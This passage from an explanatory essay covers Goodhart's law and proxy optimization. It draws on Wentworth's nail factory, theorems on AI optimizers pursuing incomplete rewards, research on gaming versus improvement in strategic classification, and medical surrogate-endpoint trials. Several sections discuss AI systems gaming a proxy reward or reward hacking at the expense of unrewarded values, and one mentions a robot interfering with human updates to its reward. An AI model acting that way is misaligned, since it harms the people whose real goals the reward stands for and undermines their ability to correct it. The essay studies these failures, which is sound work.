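In a well-known story, which may have begun as a joke, a Soviet factory was judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* uses the story to work out when a cause proxy is safe. The real goal is the economic value of the nails, which depends on their number, size and strength, so the number of nails is a true cause of value.

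Suppose the manager can only decide how many machines to buy. More machines make more nails without changing their size or strength, so the nail count ranks the options correctly. If the manager can also choose the mould, a smaller mould produces more nails from the same metal, but the nails are smaller. Ranking the moulds by nail count alone would then put the smallest one first.

Wentworth concludes that a proxy works if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every causal path from the things the optimizer controls to the goal goes through it. The nail count is a bottleneck for a manager who controls only the machines, but not for one who also controls the moulds. The same proxy, in the same position in the graph, can therefore be safe for one manager and unsafe for the other. Similarly, an AI system that learns a new kind of action can make a safe proxy unsafe, even though neither the reward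 nor the goal has changed.

Even if M is a bottleneck, rewarding it works only while G keeps rising with M. If customers need only a million nails and surplus nails cost money to store, an order for ten million does harm even if the manager controls only the machines.

Having parallel causes doesn't always lead to trouble either. If the factory starts with a random mould, the mould is as likely to be too big as too small. If it is too big, switching to a smaller one improves both the number of nails and their size. Wentworth points out that most real systems do not start from a random point, because people have already made the easy improvements. Everyone at the factory agrees to a change that produces more nails without making them worse, so the remaining options are trade-offs that the sales and quality departments argue over.

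Economists call such a point Pareto optimal, meaning that nothing can be improved without making something else worse. From there, making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. The total value may still rise for a while, for instance if the factory had been sacrificing too much quantity for quality, but eventually it falls.

Wentworth's argument is about what to expect, and it includes no data on how close real organisations are to the frontier. But it suggests why a proxy might look good early on and fail later. A new factory or an untrained AI system can be improved in many ways without making anything else worse, so M and G can rise together until those improvements run out.

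### The same problem on a circle

A reader of Wentworth's post, Miguel, proposed a simple mathematical version, and Wentworth refined it. Let

G = x + y, with x² + y² at most 2.

The limit stands for a shared resource, such as metal or time. Someone can measure x but not y, so they use x as the proxy. Both x and y are direct causes of G, and each extra unit of x adds one unit to G if y stays the same.

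Start at x = 0.5 and y = 1, which is inside the circle, and push up x.

| x | y | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 1.41 (√2) | 0.00 | 1.41 |

At first x can increase without changing y, and G rises from 1.5 to 2. At (1, 1) the path reaches the edge of the circle, and from there every further increase in x lowers y. Raising x by 20% beyond the best point lowers G by only 0.05, while the last 1% of x lowers it by 0.19. A developer who checked G shortly after the peak might well conclude that nothing was wrong.

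Whether the optimizer does harm overall depends on where it starts. From (0.5, 1), G ends slightly lower than it began. But from (0, 0), pushing x to its limit raises G from 0 to 1.41, so even pursuing the proxy to the extreme is better than doing nothing.

In Miguel's first version, x² + y² had to equal 2 exactly, which put every case on the edge. Wentworth objected that it was then unclear why anyone would think x a good proxy. A quick calculation for positive x and y supports the objection, because x tracks G better inside the circle, where there is still slack. The correlation between x and G is 0.59 for points spread evenly over the inside of the quarter circle, but only 0.20 for points spread evenly along its edge.

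### What happens when a reward leaves something out

The losses on the circle are limited, because increasing x can't remove more y than there is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that in other cases the losses have no limit. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources mean that these can't all be increased without limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards some of these attributes and omits at least one.

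Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could score better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Pick any level of value, however low. Optimizing the proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

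- The states that are both possible and better than any given level form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Roughly, going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result holds for every choice of rewarded attributes and every optimization method that pushes the proxy to its limit. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the robot could push some incomplete proxy to its limit while repeatedly returning to states above a certain level of value.

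A small change to the circle example shows how this can happen. Keep G = x + y, but replace the circle with the limit

e^x + e^y ≤ 2e.

The best point is still (1, 1), with G = 2. But y can now fall without limit, and each further drop frees less of the resource for x. At y = −2, x has risen to 1.67 and G is −0.33. At y = −10, x is 1.69 and G is −8.3. The proxy x cannot exceed 1.70, but G has no lower limit. An optimizer that maximizes only x would move from y = −2 to y = −10, losing 8 points of G to gain less than 0.03 in x.

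Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends videos or articles. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. In the simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

The model's attributes affect each other only by competing for resources, so raising one never helps another, though in practice it often does. In a real recommender, for example, better engagement might also improve the community. Such links would delay the damage and could sometimes prevent it. The theorem also describes only the limit of optimization, so it doesn't predict how soon the decline begins.

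Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider three remedies.

If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. On the circle, a robot that must hold y at 1 will stop at x = 1, the best point. This requirement is difficult to meet because the robot must avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed for it.

The person can **keep updating the proxy**, checking the state of the world at regular intervals and either changing the proxy or switching the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy, the person can guarantee improvement by rewarding the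 attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. This works as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not interfere with the updates. At x = 1.2 and y = 0.75 on the circle, x yields 0.42 per unit of resource and y yields 0.67, so the person should switch to rewarding y.

**Combining the two remedies** leads to the best possible state if the robot leaves omitted attributes alone and the person keeps updating the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resource. The assumptions of both remedies must also hold.

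The remedies that update the reward require a person to see the whole state of the world and know how much each attribute currently matters. People usually use a proxy because they can't do that. Updating is still easier than writing a complete reward in advance, since a person may notice that a community has turned hostile without being able to define well-being.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) think it unclear whether people could easily avoid scenarios like these, and look for conditions under which they could not. They consider any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, in situations where almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present. A very capable agent pursuing even a slightly wrong reward is then likely to end up with one of those worse outcomes. A safe reward would need more information about what people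 want than anyone could practically supply. An agent that acts at random does little damage, because reaching the extreme outcomes takes skill.

Their solution is to limit how capable the agent is. They prove that, under their conditions, the right limit avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. On the circle, this would mean an optimizer just strong enough to raise x to 1. Choosing that limit in advance requires knowing roughly where the trade-offs begin. Tracking the proxy x doesn't reveal this, because x keeps rising smoothly after G starts to fall.

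## When does rewarding an effect or a correlate still improve the goal?

Research on how people respond to algorithmic decisions often starts from the rule that rewarding a cause of the goal leads people to improve, while rewarding anything else leads them to game the score. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) divides features into causal and non-causal ones on this basis. Studying more to get into a school changes a causal feature and makes someone a better student, but changing a non-causal feature does not. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) similarly classes unit tests, small programs that check a piece of software, as a symptom of good code and not a cause.

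The rule holds when someone sets M directly. But an effect of the goal also rises when the goal rises, and a common-cause proxy rises when the shared cause does. A pupil can get a better mark by learning more, by copying, or by altering the register, and only learning more is useful to the school. How the reward changes G therefore depends on how the optimizer raises M, and it will usually use the easiest method.

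### Where the optimizer intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant's three kinds of causal failure come from setting a shared cause of the measure M and the goal G, a step between G and M, or M itself. Which of these is set affects both the level of G and how well M measures it, and the two don't always rise or fall together.

The scores on the two tests from earlier both depend on test-taking skill, X. If X and the noise in each score all have a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 0.5. If average skill starts at 0, a teacher who brings every pupil to exactly X = 2 raises the average on both tests by 2, but the correlation drops to 0 because skill no longer varies between pupils. If the teacher instead adds 2 to each pupil's skill, both averages rise just as much and the correlation stays at 0.5.

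With a step between the goal and the proxy, the graph is

G → X → M.

Let G be the quality of the water in a town's pipes, X the contents of a sample bottle and M the laboratory's result. A company that filters the sample before sending it to the laboratory gets a clean result without improving the town's water. If the filter brings every sample to the same purity, M no longer depends on G.

The company could also alter the laboratory's report, which changes only M. Manheim and Garrabrant note that M remains partly useful as a measure if someone alters only some of the scores. Filtering the sample and forging the report have the same result for the town, but a sealed bottle prevents the filtering, while having the laboratory report directly to the inspector prevents the forgery.

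This list of failures leaves out cleaning the water, the route that makes an effect proxy worth rewarding. By cleaning the water, the company acts on a cause of G, which improves G and, in turn, M.

| What the optimizer sets to one good value | Average G | M as a measure of G afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause of M and G | Rises | Useless |
| A step between G and M | Stays as it was | Useless |
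| M itself | Stays as it was | Useless |
| A cause of G, where G causes M | Rises | Still useful |

The table assumes the simplest graph for each row, with independent noise. In the last row, M stays useful because G still causes it. If G = X + noise and M = G + noise, where X and both noise terms again have variance 1, the correlation between M and G is 0.82. Setting X to the same value for everyone lowers it only to 0.71.

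### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) combines a model of how a person responds to a scoring rule with a model of how that response affects the goal, to work out which of these routes people will take.

In the model of the person, an institution publishes a rule f that turns a list of features x into a score. The person can change the features by an amount a, at a cost c(a; x), and picks the change that makes

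f(x + a) − c(a; x)

as large as possible. This choice is the person's best response. Their running example is a company that screens applicants for programming jobs partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which are public software projects that anyone can help to write. An applicant who learns of this may decide to contribute more.

Contributing more to raise the score makes an applicant a better programmer if writing contributions builds skill. If skilled people contribute more but contributing teaches them nothing, the extra contributions don't change the applicant's skill.

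Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule produces as

I(f) = average G after everyone has responded − average G before.

The comparison is causal, based on what G would have been for the same people, in the same background circumstances, with the changed features. A rule incentivizes improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise, so a rule that lowers G or has no effect on it counts as gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can incentivize improvement overall while leaving some people worse off. The paper also defines improvement for a single set of features.

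The institution draws the line between gaming and improvement. Miller and colleagues point out that people may have legitimate reasons to influence how a system scores them, even when its operator would call it gaming. The line can also be blurred in practice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven ways teachers prepare pupils for a test. Supporters of high-stakes testing want three of them: working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. Cheating is at the other end, and practices such as coaching and shifting time towards tested material are in between.

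Miller and colleagues also prove that finding a rule with positive improvement is, in general, as hard as working out which way the arrows in the causal graph point. One of their examples shows that knowing the arrows is still not enough to tell whether a given rule will improve the goal.

### One graph, three outcomes

In the example, a feature X causes the goal, and the goal causes the proxy:

X → G → M, with G = X + noise and M = G + noise.

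The institution rewards only M, which is an effect of G, and each extra unit of M is worth 1 to the person. Let a be the change the person makes in X, and b the change in M. The cost is

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²).

C₁₁ is the cost of changing X, and C₂₂ is the cost of changing M. The cross-cost, C₁₂, measures how changing one affects the cost of changing the other. When it is negative, raising both together costs less than the total cost of raising each separately. Miller and colleagues also set C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, which simplifies the algebra.

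The best response takes three steps:

1. A change in X earns nothing by itself, so the person chooses the a that makes any given b as cheap as possible. That happens when C₁₁a + C₁₂b = 0, or a = −(C₁₂/C₁₁)b.
2. The person keeps raising M until the next bit costs as much as it earns, so C₁₂a + C₂₂b = 1.
3. Putting the expression for a into this equation gives b(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)/C₁₁ = 1. The bracket equals 1, so b = C₁₁ and a = −C₁₂.

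G moves one for one with X, and a direct change to M doesn't touch it. The improvement is therefore −C₁₂.

To see what this means in numbers, let C₁₁ = 1 and C₂₂ = 1 + C₁₂², which satisfies the condition for any cross-cost.

| Cross-cost C₁₂ | Change in X | Change in M | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |

All three rows have the same arrows and the same reward, and M rises by exactly 1 in each, so someone who watched only M could not tell the rows apart.

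In the top row, raising M by 1 without changing X would take 0.625 units of effort. Also raising X by half a unit reduces the total to 0.5, so the person improves in order to save effort. In the bottom row, the person makes the same saving by letting X fall. For example, an applicant might stop studying to free up evenings for padding a list of contributions.

A negative cross-cost may look like a special assumption, but it follows from the graph if the person gets the benefit of the arrows. Let raising X by a cost ½a², and let faking an extra amount d of M cost ½d². A rise in X passes through G to M, so the total rise in M is b = a + d. Writing the cost in terms of a and b gives

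½a² + ½(b − a)² = ½(2a² − 2ab + b²),

which means C₁₁ = 2, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 1. The best response is then to raise X by 1 and M by 2. Half of the rise in M comes from a real improvement in the goal, and the other half is fake.

A cross-cost of zero describes someone who gets no such benefit. For example, the company may read the list of contributions before any new skill could add to it, so any extra contributions must be padding. The delay between learning a skill and contributing more can therefore be enough to make a useful effect proxy useless. An employer who wants applicants to learn something should announce the rule early enough for new skills to show up in their contributions.

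Rewarding a correlate can also lower G when people improve their score by giving up something that helps them. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's argument about child-welfare agencies, which may use a risk score that counts a family's past use of food stamps or public housing. Hardship can lead to both the use of these services and trouble at home, so past use helps predict risk. But a family that gives up food stamps to get a better score has less food and still faces the same hardship. Similarly, the cobra bounty is supposed to have left the colony with more cobras than before.

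None of this would be detectable from the correlation between M and G. In Miller and colleagues' example, everyone faces the same costs and makes the same changes, so their ranking by M does not change. With noise of variance 1, the correlation is 0.82 both before and after the response in all three rows of the table. In the shared-cause intervention, by contrast, G improved and the correlation vanished, much as in the selection outcome that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign.

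*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, proposes checking instead whether each improvement in the proxy is matched by an improvement in the goal. It compares this to the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimization stops being useful when gains in the proxy no longer bring gains in the goal. In the top row of the table, G rises by half a unit for each unit gained in M, while in the other rows it stays flat or falls. Measuring this ratio requires observing G after the optimizer has responded, but a small sample of cases may be enough.

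### When faking gets cheaper

Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, study the same chain with a limited budget. A person can raise X by a and add d directly to M, as long as a² + d² stays within the budget. The proxy is

M = αG + noise,

where α is the strength of the effect of the goal on the proxy. The person's best response has a/d = α. If G barely affects M, nearly the whole budget goes into faking, as the simple rule predicts. But if G has a strong effect on M, nearly all of it goes into X, and rewarding this effect works almost as well as rewarding the cause would.

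The difficulty of faking matters in the same way as the strength of the effect. Suppose α and the budget are both 1, and faking uses kd² of the budget instead of d². G can then rise by at most 1.

| Price of faking, k | Share of budget spent on X | Rise in G | Rise in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.10 | 10.05 |

As faking gets easier, the proxy M rises more and the goal G improves less, so the largest gain in G comes with the smallest rise in M.

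Easy faking drives out honest work only if the two compete for something limited, such as hours in the day, or if the person needs only so much of M. Neither was true in the earlier set-up, where the person could always put in more effort and faking did not make honest work harder. There, easy faking does not reduce G at all. If faking takes a hundredth of the effort, the person still raises X by 1 and simply adds 100 fake units of M instead of one. M is then a very poor measure of G, but rewarding it still improves G as much as before. A pass mark changes this because it limits how much M the person needs. Suppose an applicant needs M to rise by 1. If faking takes as much effort as real work, half of the rise will be real. If it takes a hundredth of the effort, only about 1% will be.

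Yan and colleagues apply the argument to admission to doctoral programmes. A university wants applicants with research ability, and it relies heavily on recommendation letters and early papers, which are effects of that ability, not causes. Applicants cannot easily alter a professor's letter, so one might hope that the most efficient way to get a better letter is to do better research. In that case, rewarding the letter also rewards the research, unless applicants can write their own letters for a busy professor to sign.

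Yan and colleagues also explain why institutions use effects when causes are available. If every feature is a cause of G, the rule that predicts G most accurately also improves it most. But the known causes leave part of G unexplained. Two students may take the same courses and end up with very different ability, and a letter can show that difference. Adding the letter improves the prediction but gives applicants something new to put effort into. Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of improvement in G can be large or small. In one setting, any accurate rule barely improves G, while in another, a rule that uses only the effect is accurate and improves G almost as much as possible.

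### How suddenly the route changes

The examples so far have costs that rise faster and faster, so people mix honest work and faking. With other costs the choice is all or nothing. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, model a person who wants to pass a test at the lowest cost and knows how each feature affects the others. If costs are linear, so that each further unit of effort costs the same, the person can do no better than put everything into one feature. It is the one that contributes most to the score per unit of cost, counting its effects on other features. For costs that grow with a power p above 1, the person spreads the effort, and each feature gets an amount proportional to

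(contribution / cost)^(1/(p − 1)).

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a mark and an hour of cheating adds 3. If both activities take the same effort per hour, however long the student spends on them, the student only cheats. If the effort for each grows with the square of the hours spent on it (p = 2), the student spends 40% of the time on study.

The difference matters most near the tipping point. If stricter supervision lowers the yield of cheating from 2.1 points an hour to 1.9, a student with linear costs switches from cheating all the time to studying all the time. With p = 2, the share of time spent studying rises only from 49% to 51%. Under linear costs, a small change in the other direction could therefore ruin a proxy that had worked perfectly until then, with no warning in the earlier results.

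Efthymiou and colleagues also separate what is causal from what is desirable. Even when M causes G, it can matter how M is changed. High cholesterol is a cause of heart disease, and a patient can lower it through diet or with a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer the diet because it has other benefits and the drug may have side effects. A reward for low cholesterol leaves the choice to the patient.

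### Rewarding two effects at once

If a single effect is too easy to fake, rewarding several together may help. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with a class in which the teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark. A student with a fixed amount of effort can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet. A unit of effort raises both marks by 2 if spent studying, but raises only one mark, by 3, if spent on either kind of cheating.

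If only the test or only the homework counts, a unit of cheating adds 3 to the grade and a unit of study adds 2, so the student does better by cheating. If each mark counts for half of the grade, a unit of study still adds 2 because it raises both marks, while a unit of cheating adds only 1.5 because it raises just one. When marks rise in proportion to effort, the student will study as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

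Rewarding marks no longer makes the student study if cheating raises them enough. Suppose each unit of cheating raises a mark by 5. The student can then replace one unit of study with 0.4 units of cheating on the test and 0.4 units of copying, which keeps both marks the same and leaves 0.2 units of effort to raise them further. No grading scheme can then make the student study, as long as better marks never lead to a worse grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the marks will get the student to study. So if no weighted sum works, no more elaborate scheme that rewards better marks will work either.

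With two equally weighted marks like these, study can remain the better use of effort until cheating is twice as productive as study. By the same calculation, five marks would raise that limit to five times, provided that each mark needs its own separate cheat. But if the student can get into the teacher's gradebook and raise both marks by 3 with a single unit of effort, cheating is again the better use of effort, and adding more marks to the same gradebook won't help.

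Kleinberg and Raghavan also give the example of a review site, which could rank restaurants by both their ratings and their number of visitors. An owner can pay for false reviews or for people to check in at the door, but better food improves both measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan are more doubtful about keeping the rule secret, because people can often infer it from the decisions, and those who know how the system works gain an advantage over others.

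All of this requires the teacher to know how productive each kind of effort is and the student to respond rationally. A teacher who doesn't know about a new way to cheat will leave it out of the calculation.

### Optimizers that do not know the graph

The people in these models know how their actions affect M and choose accordingly. An optimizer may also go wrong because it lacks this knowledge. Majka and colleagues study this problem in three structures: confounding, mirror confounding and cascading. Each contains a goal, a proxy, the variables a model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. Mirror confounding is new, and they adapted cascading from earlier work.

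Ashton's dog had this sort of problem. It was rewarded for the walk but learned to press the barometer's button, and better knowledge of the graph would have fixed that. When the reward is for M, though, the same knowledge can make G worse. An applicant who believes that only real skill leads to good contributions will acquire the skill, while one who understands exactly what the company counts may find that padding is enough.

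Partial knowledge has mixed effects. Efthymiou and colleagues find that uncertain people favour the features they expect to matter more and are surer about, and that they may spread their effort over several features even with linear costs. A student who doubts that a cheat will work therefore has a reason to study as well. But if a patient knows what a statin does and is unsure what a change of diet would do, that favours taking the statin.

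### What more capability does

Each of these models takes as given the possible actions and the effort each requires. A more capable optimizer has more actions to choose from, and some may raise M with less effort. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an effect proxy can serve the goal under a weak optimizer and fail under a strong one, even if the reward and the arrows between M and G stay the same.

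Greater capability can also help achieve the goal. In the class with one mark, a student who learns twice as fast gets 4 points from a unit of study and still only 3 from cheating, so the student studies and the single mark is enough. If study and cheating improve by the same factor, the student's choice doesn't change. Greater capability does harm when it improves methods that bypass the goal more than methods that advance it.

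In many cases, it is reasonable to expect that rewarding an effect will improve the goal only while the agent's capabilities are limited, because achieving the goal and producing the effect without it face different limits. A water company can't supply clean water without removing the contaminants, however clever its engineers are. But to get a clean result, it only has to satisfy the test, which usually stays the same while the engineers get better. Marklund and colleagues have a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' law": an imperfect reward can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This holds however little information about people's wishes goes into the reward, but it doesn't distinguish causes of the goal from its effects.

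The software company's screening rule could fail in this way without anyone changing it. When applicants had to become good programmers to write good open-source code, the rule may have made them better. An applicant with a tool that writes passable contributions no longer needs the skill, and will use the tool instead of learning to program well.

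## What have medical trials shown about treating causes and correlates?

Medicine is the best-tested case of proxy optimization, because clinical trials often measure both the proxy and the goal after researchers have intervened. The goal is usually to prolong life or prevent an illness, and the results can take years to observe. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for the goal that they can measure sooner or more easily. In cancer trials, for example, tumour shrinkage may stand in for survival. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fever vaccines. The virus does not circulate in Europe, so researchers there measure antibodies in the blood instead of counting infections.

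The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug based on a surrogate alone. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two such approvals. The FDA approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later a trial showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared visible plaque from the brain. Hsiao and colleagues classify aducanumab as having no effect on patients' outcomes, and its maker has since withdrawn it.

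In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment by lot. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, so a large difference in outcomes must be due to the treatment. But the researchers don't set the surrogate directly, so a trial tests only one way of changing it. Another drug that changes the surrogate by the same amount may affect patients differently. Even the Jardiance result does not prove that lower glucose saved lives, since the drug may have helped in some other way.

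### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and that a portable monitor had recorded at least six extra beats an hour.

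Doctors first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, and only patients for whom it did entered the randomized comparison. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate. The researchers followed the patients for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Flecainide or encainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
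| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In all, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. NEJM Clinician (1991) calls the difference highly significant, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of it. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, that trial also ended early because more patients died on the drug, even though it suppressed the extra beats.

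Deaths more than doubled, whereas suppressing a mere correlate of sudden death should have left the death rate unchanged. Either the drugs harmed patients in some other way, or suppressing extra beats was itself harmful. Any benefit from suppressing the beats was smaller than the harm, so we can't tell from the trial whether extra beats cause some deaths or are only a correlate, with damaged heart muscle causing both.

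How the drugs killed people remained unclear. Non-fatal events, including heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that the drugs made such events more deadly rather than more frequent. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the result to all heart disease, because CAST included only people who had recently had a heart attack. The same drug's balance of benefit and harm may differ in other patients.

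### Raising HDL and lowering LDL

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer, so both looked like good targets for drugs.

Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72% and LDL had fallen 25%. The researchers planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib. The death rate was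 58% higher in that group, and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher.

Torcetrapib had raised HDL and lowered LDL, improving both proxies. Even if HDL were only a correlate, the fall in LDL should have helped. But the drug also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These side effects are a likely reason for the harm.

Other drugs that raised HDL did little better. *CANHEART* reported in 2016 that all the existing ones, both CETP blockers and slow-release niacin, had failed to improve outcomes in large trials. Anacetrapib, another CETP blocker, succeeded in the 2017 REVEAL trial of about 30,000 patients, where 10.8% of those on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. The drug roughly doubled HDL, but the benefit was about what one would expect from the accompanying fall in LDL and similar particles. NewAmsterdam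 Pharma's paper on its own CETP blocker, *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), also attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL rather than higher HDL.

Drugs that lower LDL have a much better record. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, 4,444 patients with heart disease took either a statin or a placebo. The statin lowered LDL by 35%. Over a median of 5.4 years, 8% of the patients on the statin died, compared with 12% of those on placebo. In *Evaluating the relationship between circulating lipoprotein lipids and apolipoproteins* (2020), Richardson, Sanderson and colleagues consider several large trials to have settled that lowering cholesterol in the particles that clog arteries reduces heart disease.

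A statin may have effects besides lowering LDL, so one drug's success would not prove that the drug worked by lowering LDL. Evidence that LDL is a cause has to come from several ways of changing it, preferably with different side effects.

### Using genes as a randomized trial

Genes provide many more ways of changing cholesterol than drugs do. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene, more or less at random. If one version raises HDL, comparing people with and without it is like comparing the two groups in a trial that began at conception. This method is called Mendelian randomization. It requires three things:

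- The gene variant changes the proxy.
- The variant is not associated with other factors, such as wealth or diet, that affect the outcome.
- The variant affects the outcome only through the proxy.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because many genes affect more than one thing.

Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a version of the gene LIPG that raises HDL by 0.14 mmol/L but seems to leave LDL, blood pressure and other risk factors much the same. About 2.6% of people carry it. If HDL protected people as much as its usual association with heart attacks suggested, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, carriers' odds were only 1% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

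Voight and colleagues then combined variants into two scores, one of 14 variants that affected only HDL and one of 13 that affected only LDL. The table shows the odds ratio for a heart attack when cholesterol is one standard deviation higher. A ratio below 1 means a lower risk.

| | Odds ratio in observational studies | Odds ratio from genetic scores | 95% interval for genetic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
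| Higher HDL | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.68 to 1.26 |
| Higher LDL | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.69 to 2.69 |

The association with LDL became stronger when only genes were raising it, while most of the association with HDL disappeared. Individual variants showed a similar pattern. Of ten variants that raised LDL, nine clearly raised the risk of a heart attack. Of fifteen that raised HDL, only six clearly lowered the risk, and all six also changed LDL or triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. One of the fifteen went with a higher risk. LDL seems to affect the risk whichever gene changes it, but the risk that goes with higher HDL depends on which gene raises it.

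This does not prove that HDL has no effect. *Biomedical consequences of elevated cholesterol-containing lipoproteins and apolipoproteins* objects that people often cite Voight's odds ratio of 0.93 as definitive, although its interval is wide. The paper's own estimate for HDL, 0.75, lies inside that interval and would be a substantial benefit. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, used data on 122,733 people with heart disease and 424,528 without. After allowing for LDL, triglycerides, weight, diabetes and blood pressure, they still found an odds ratio of 0.87 for HDL. They also found a small protective effect at LIPG, where Voight and colleagues had found none, and concluded that HDL's effect depends on which gene raises it and how.

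Richardson and colleagues had reached a different answer by adjusting for apolipoprotein B. Each particle that can lodge in an artery wall carries exactly one molecule of this protein, so measuring the protein counts the particles. Higher HDL had an odds ratio of 0.80 on its own, and 0.91 (interval 0.74 to 1.12) after adjustment for apolipoprotein B and HDL's own main protein. Thomas and colleagues did not make this adjustment, which may explain why more of the HDL effect remained in their results. On balance, HDL looks like mostly a common-cause proxy, though it could still have a small effect of its own.

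The same adjustment also weakened the case for LDL cholesterol as a cause. Its odds ratio fell from 1.66 to 0.85, with an interval that included 1, while apolipoprotein B kept a strong effect. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the number of particles matters most. They do not conclude that LDL is harmless, because the particles always carry cholesterol and can't do their damage without the protein. LDL cholesterol and apolipoprotein B are also so closely correlated (0.96) that their effects are hard to separate. Still, the best-known cause proxy in medicine may owe much of its success to the way people lower it. The usual drugs remove whole particles, which lowers cholesterol and apolipoprotein B together. A drug that removed cholesterol from each particle without reducing the number of particles might improve the LDL reading but do little for the patient.

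### Prentice's criterion

Statisticians had meanwhile tried to define a valid surrogate. They write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, with higher values of S and Y being better, so S plays the part of the proxy M and Y the part of the goal G. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed the first practical test, which requires that

T is independent of Y, given S.

In other words, among patients with the same value of the surrogate S, knowing who took the drug doesn't help predict how they will fare. S is meant to capture everything that links the treatment to the outcome.

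The criterion sounds as if it rules out side effects, but it concerns associations and not causes. A numerical example from Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, shows the difference. Let W be a hidden factor, such as how ill a patient is, and let

S = T + W + noise

Y = −2T + S − 4W + separate noise,

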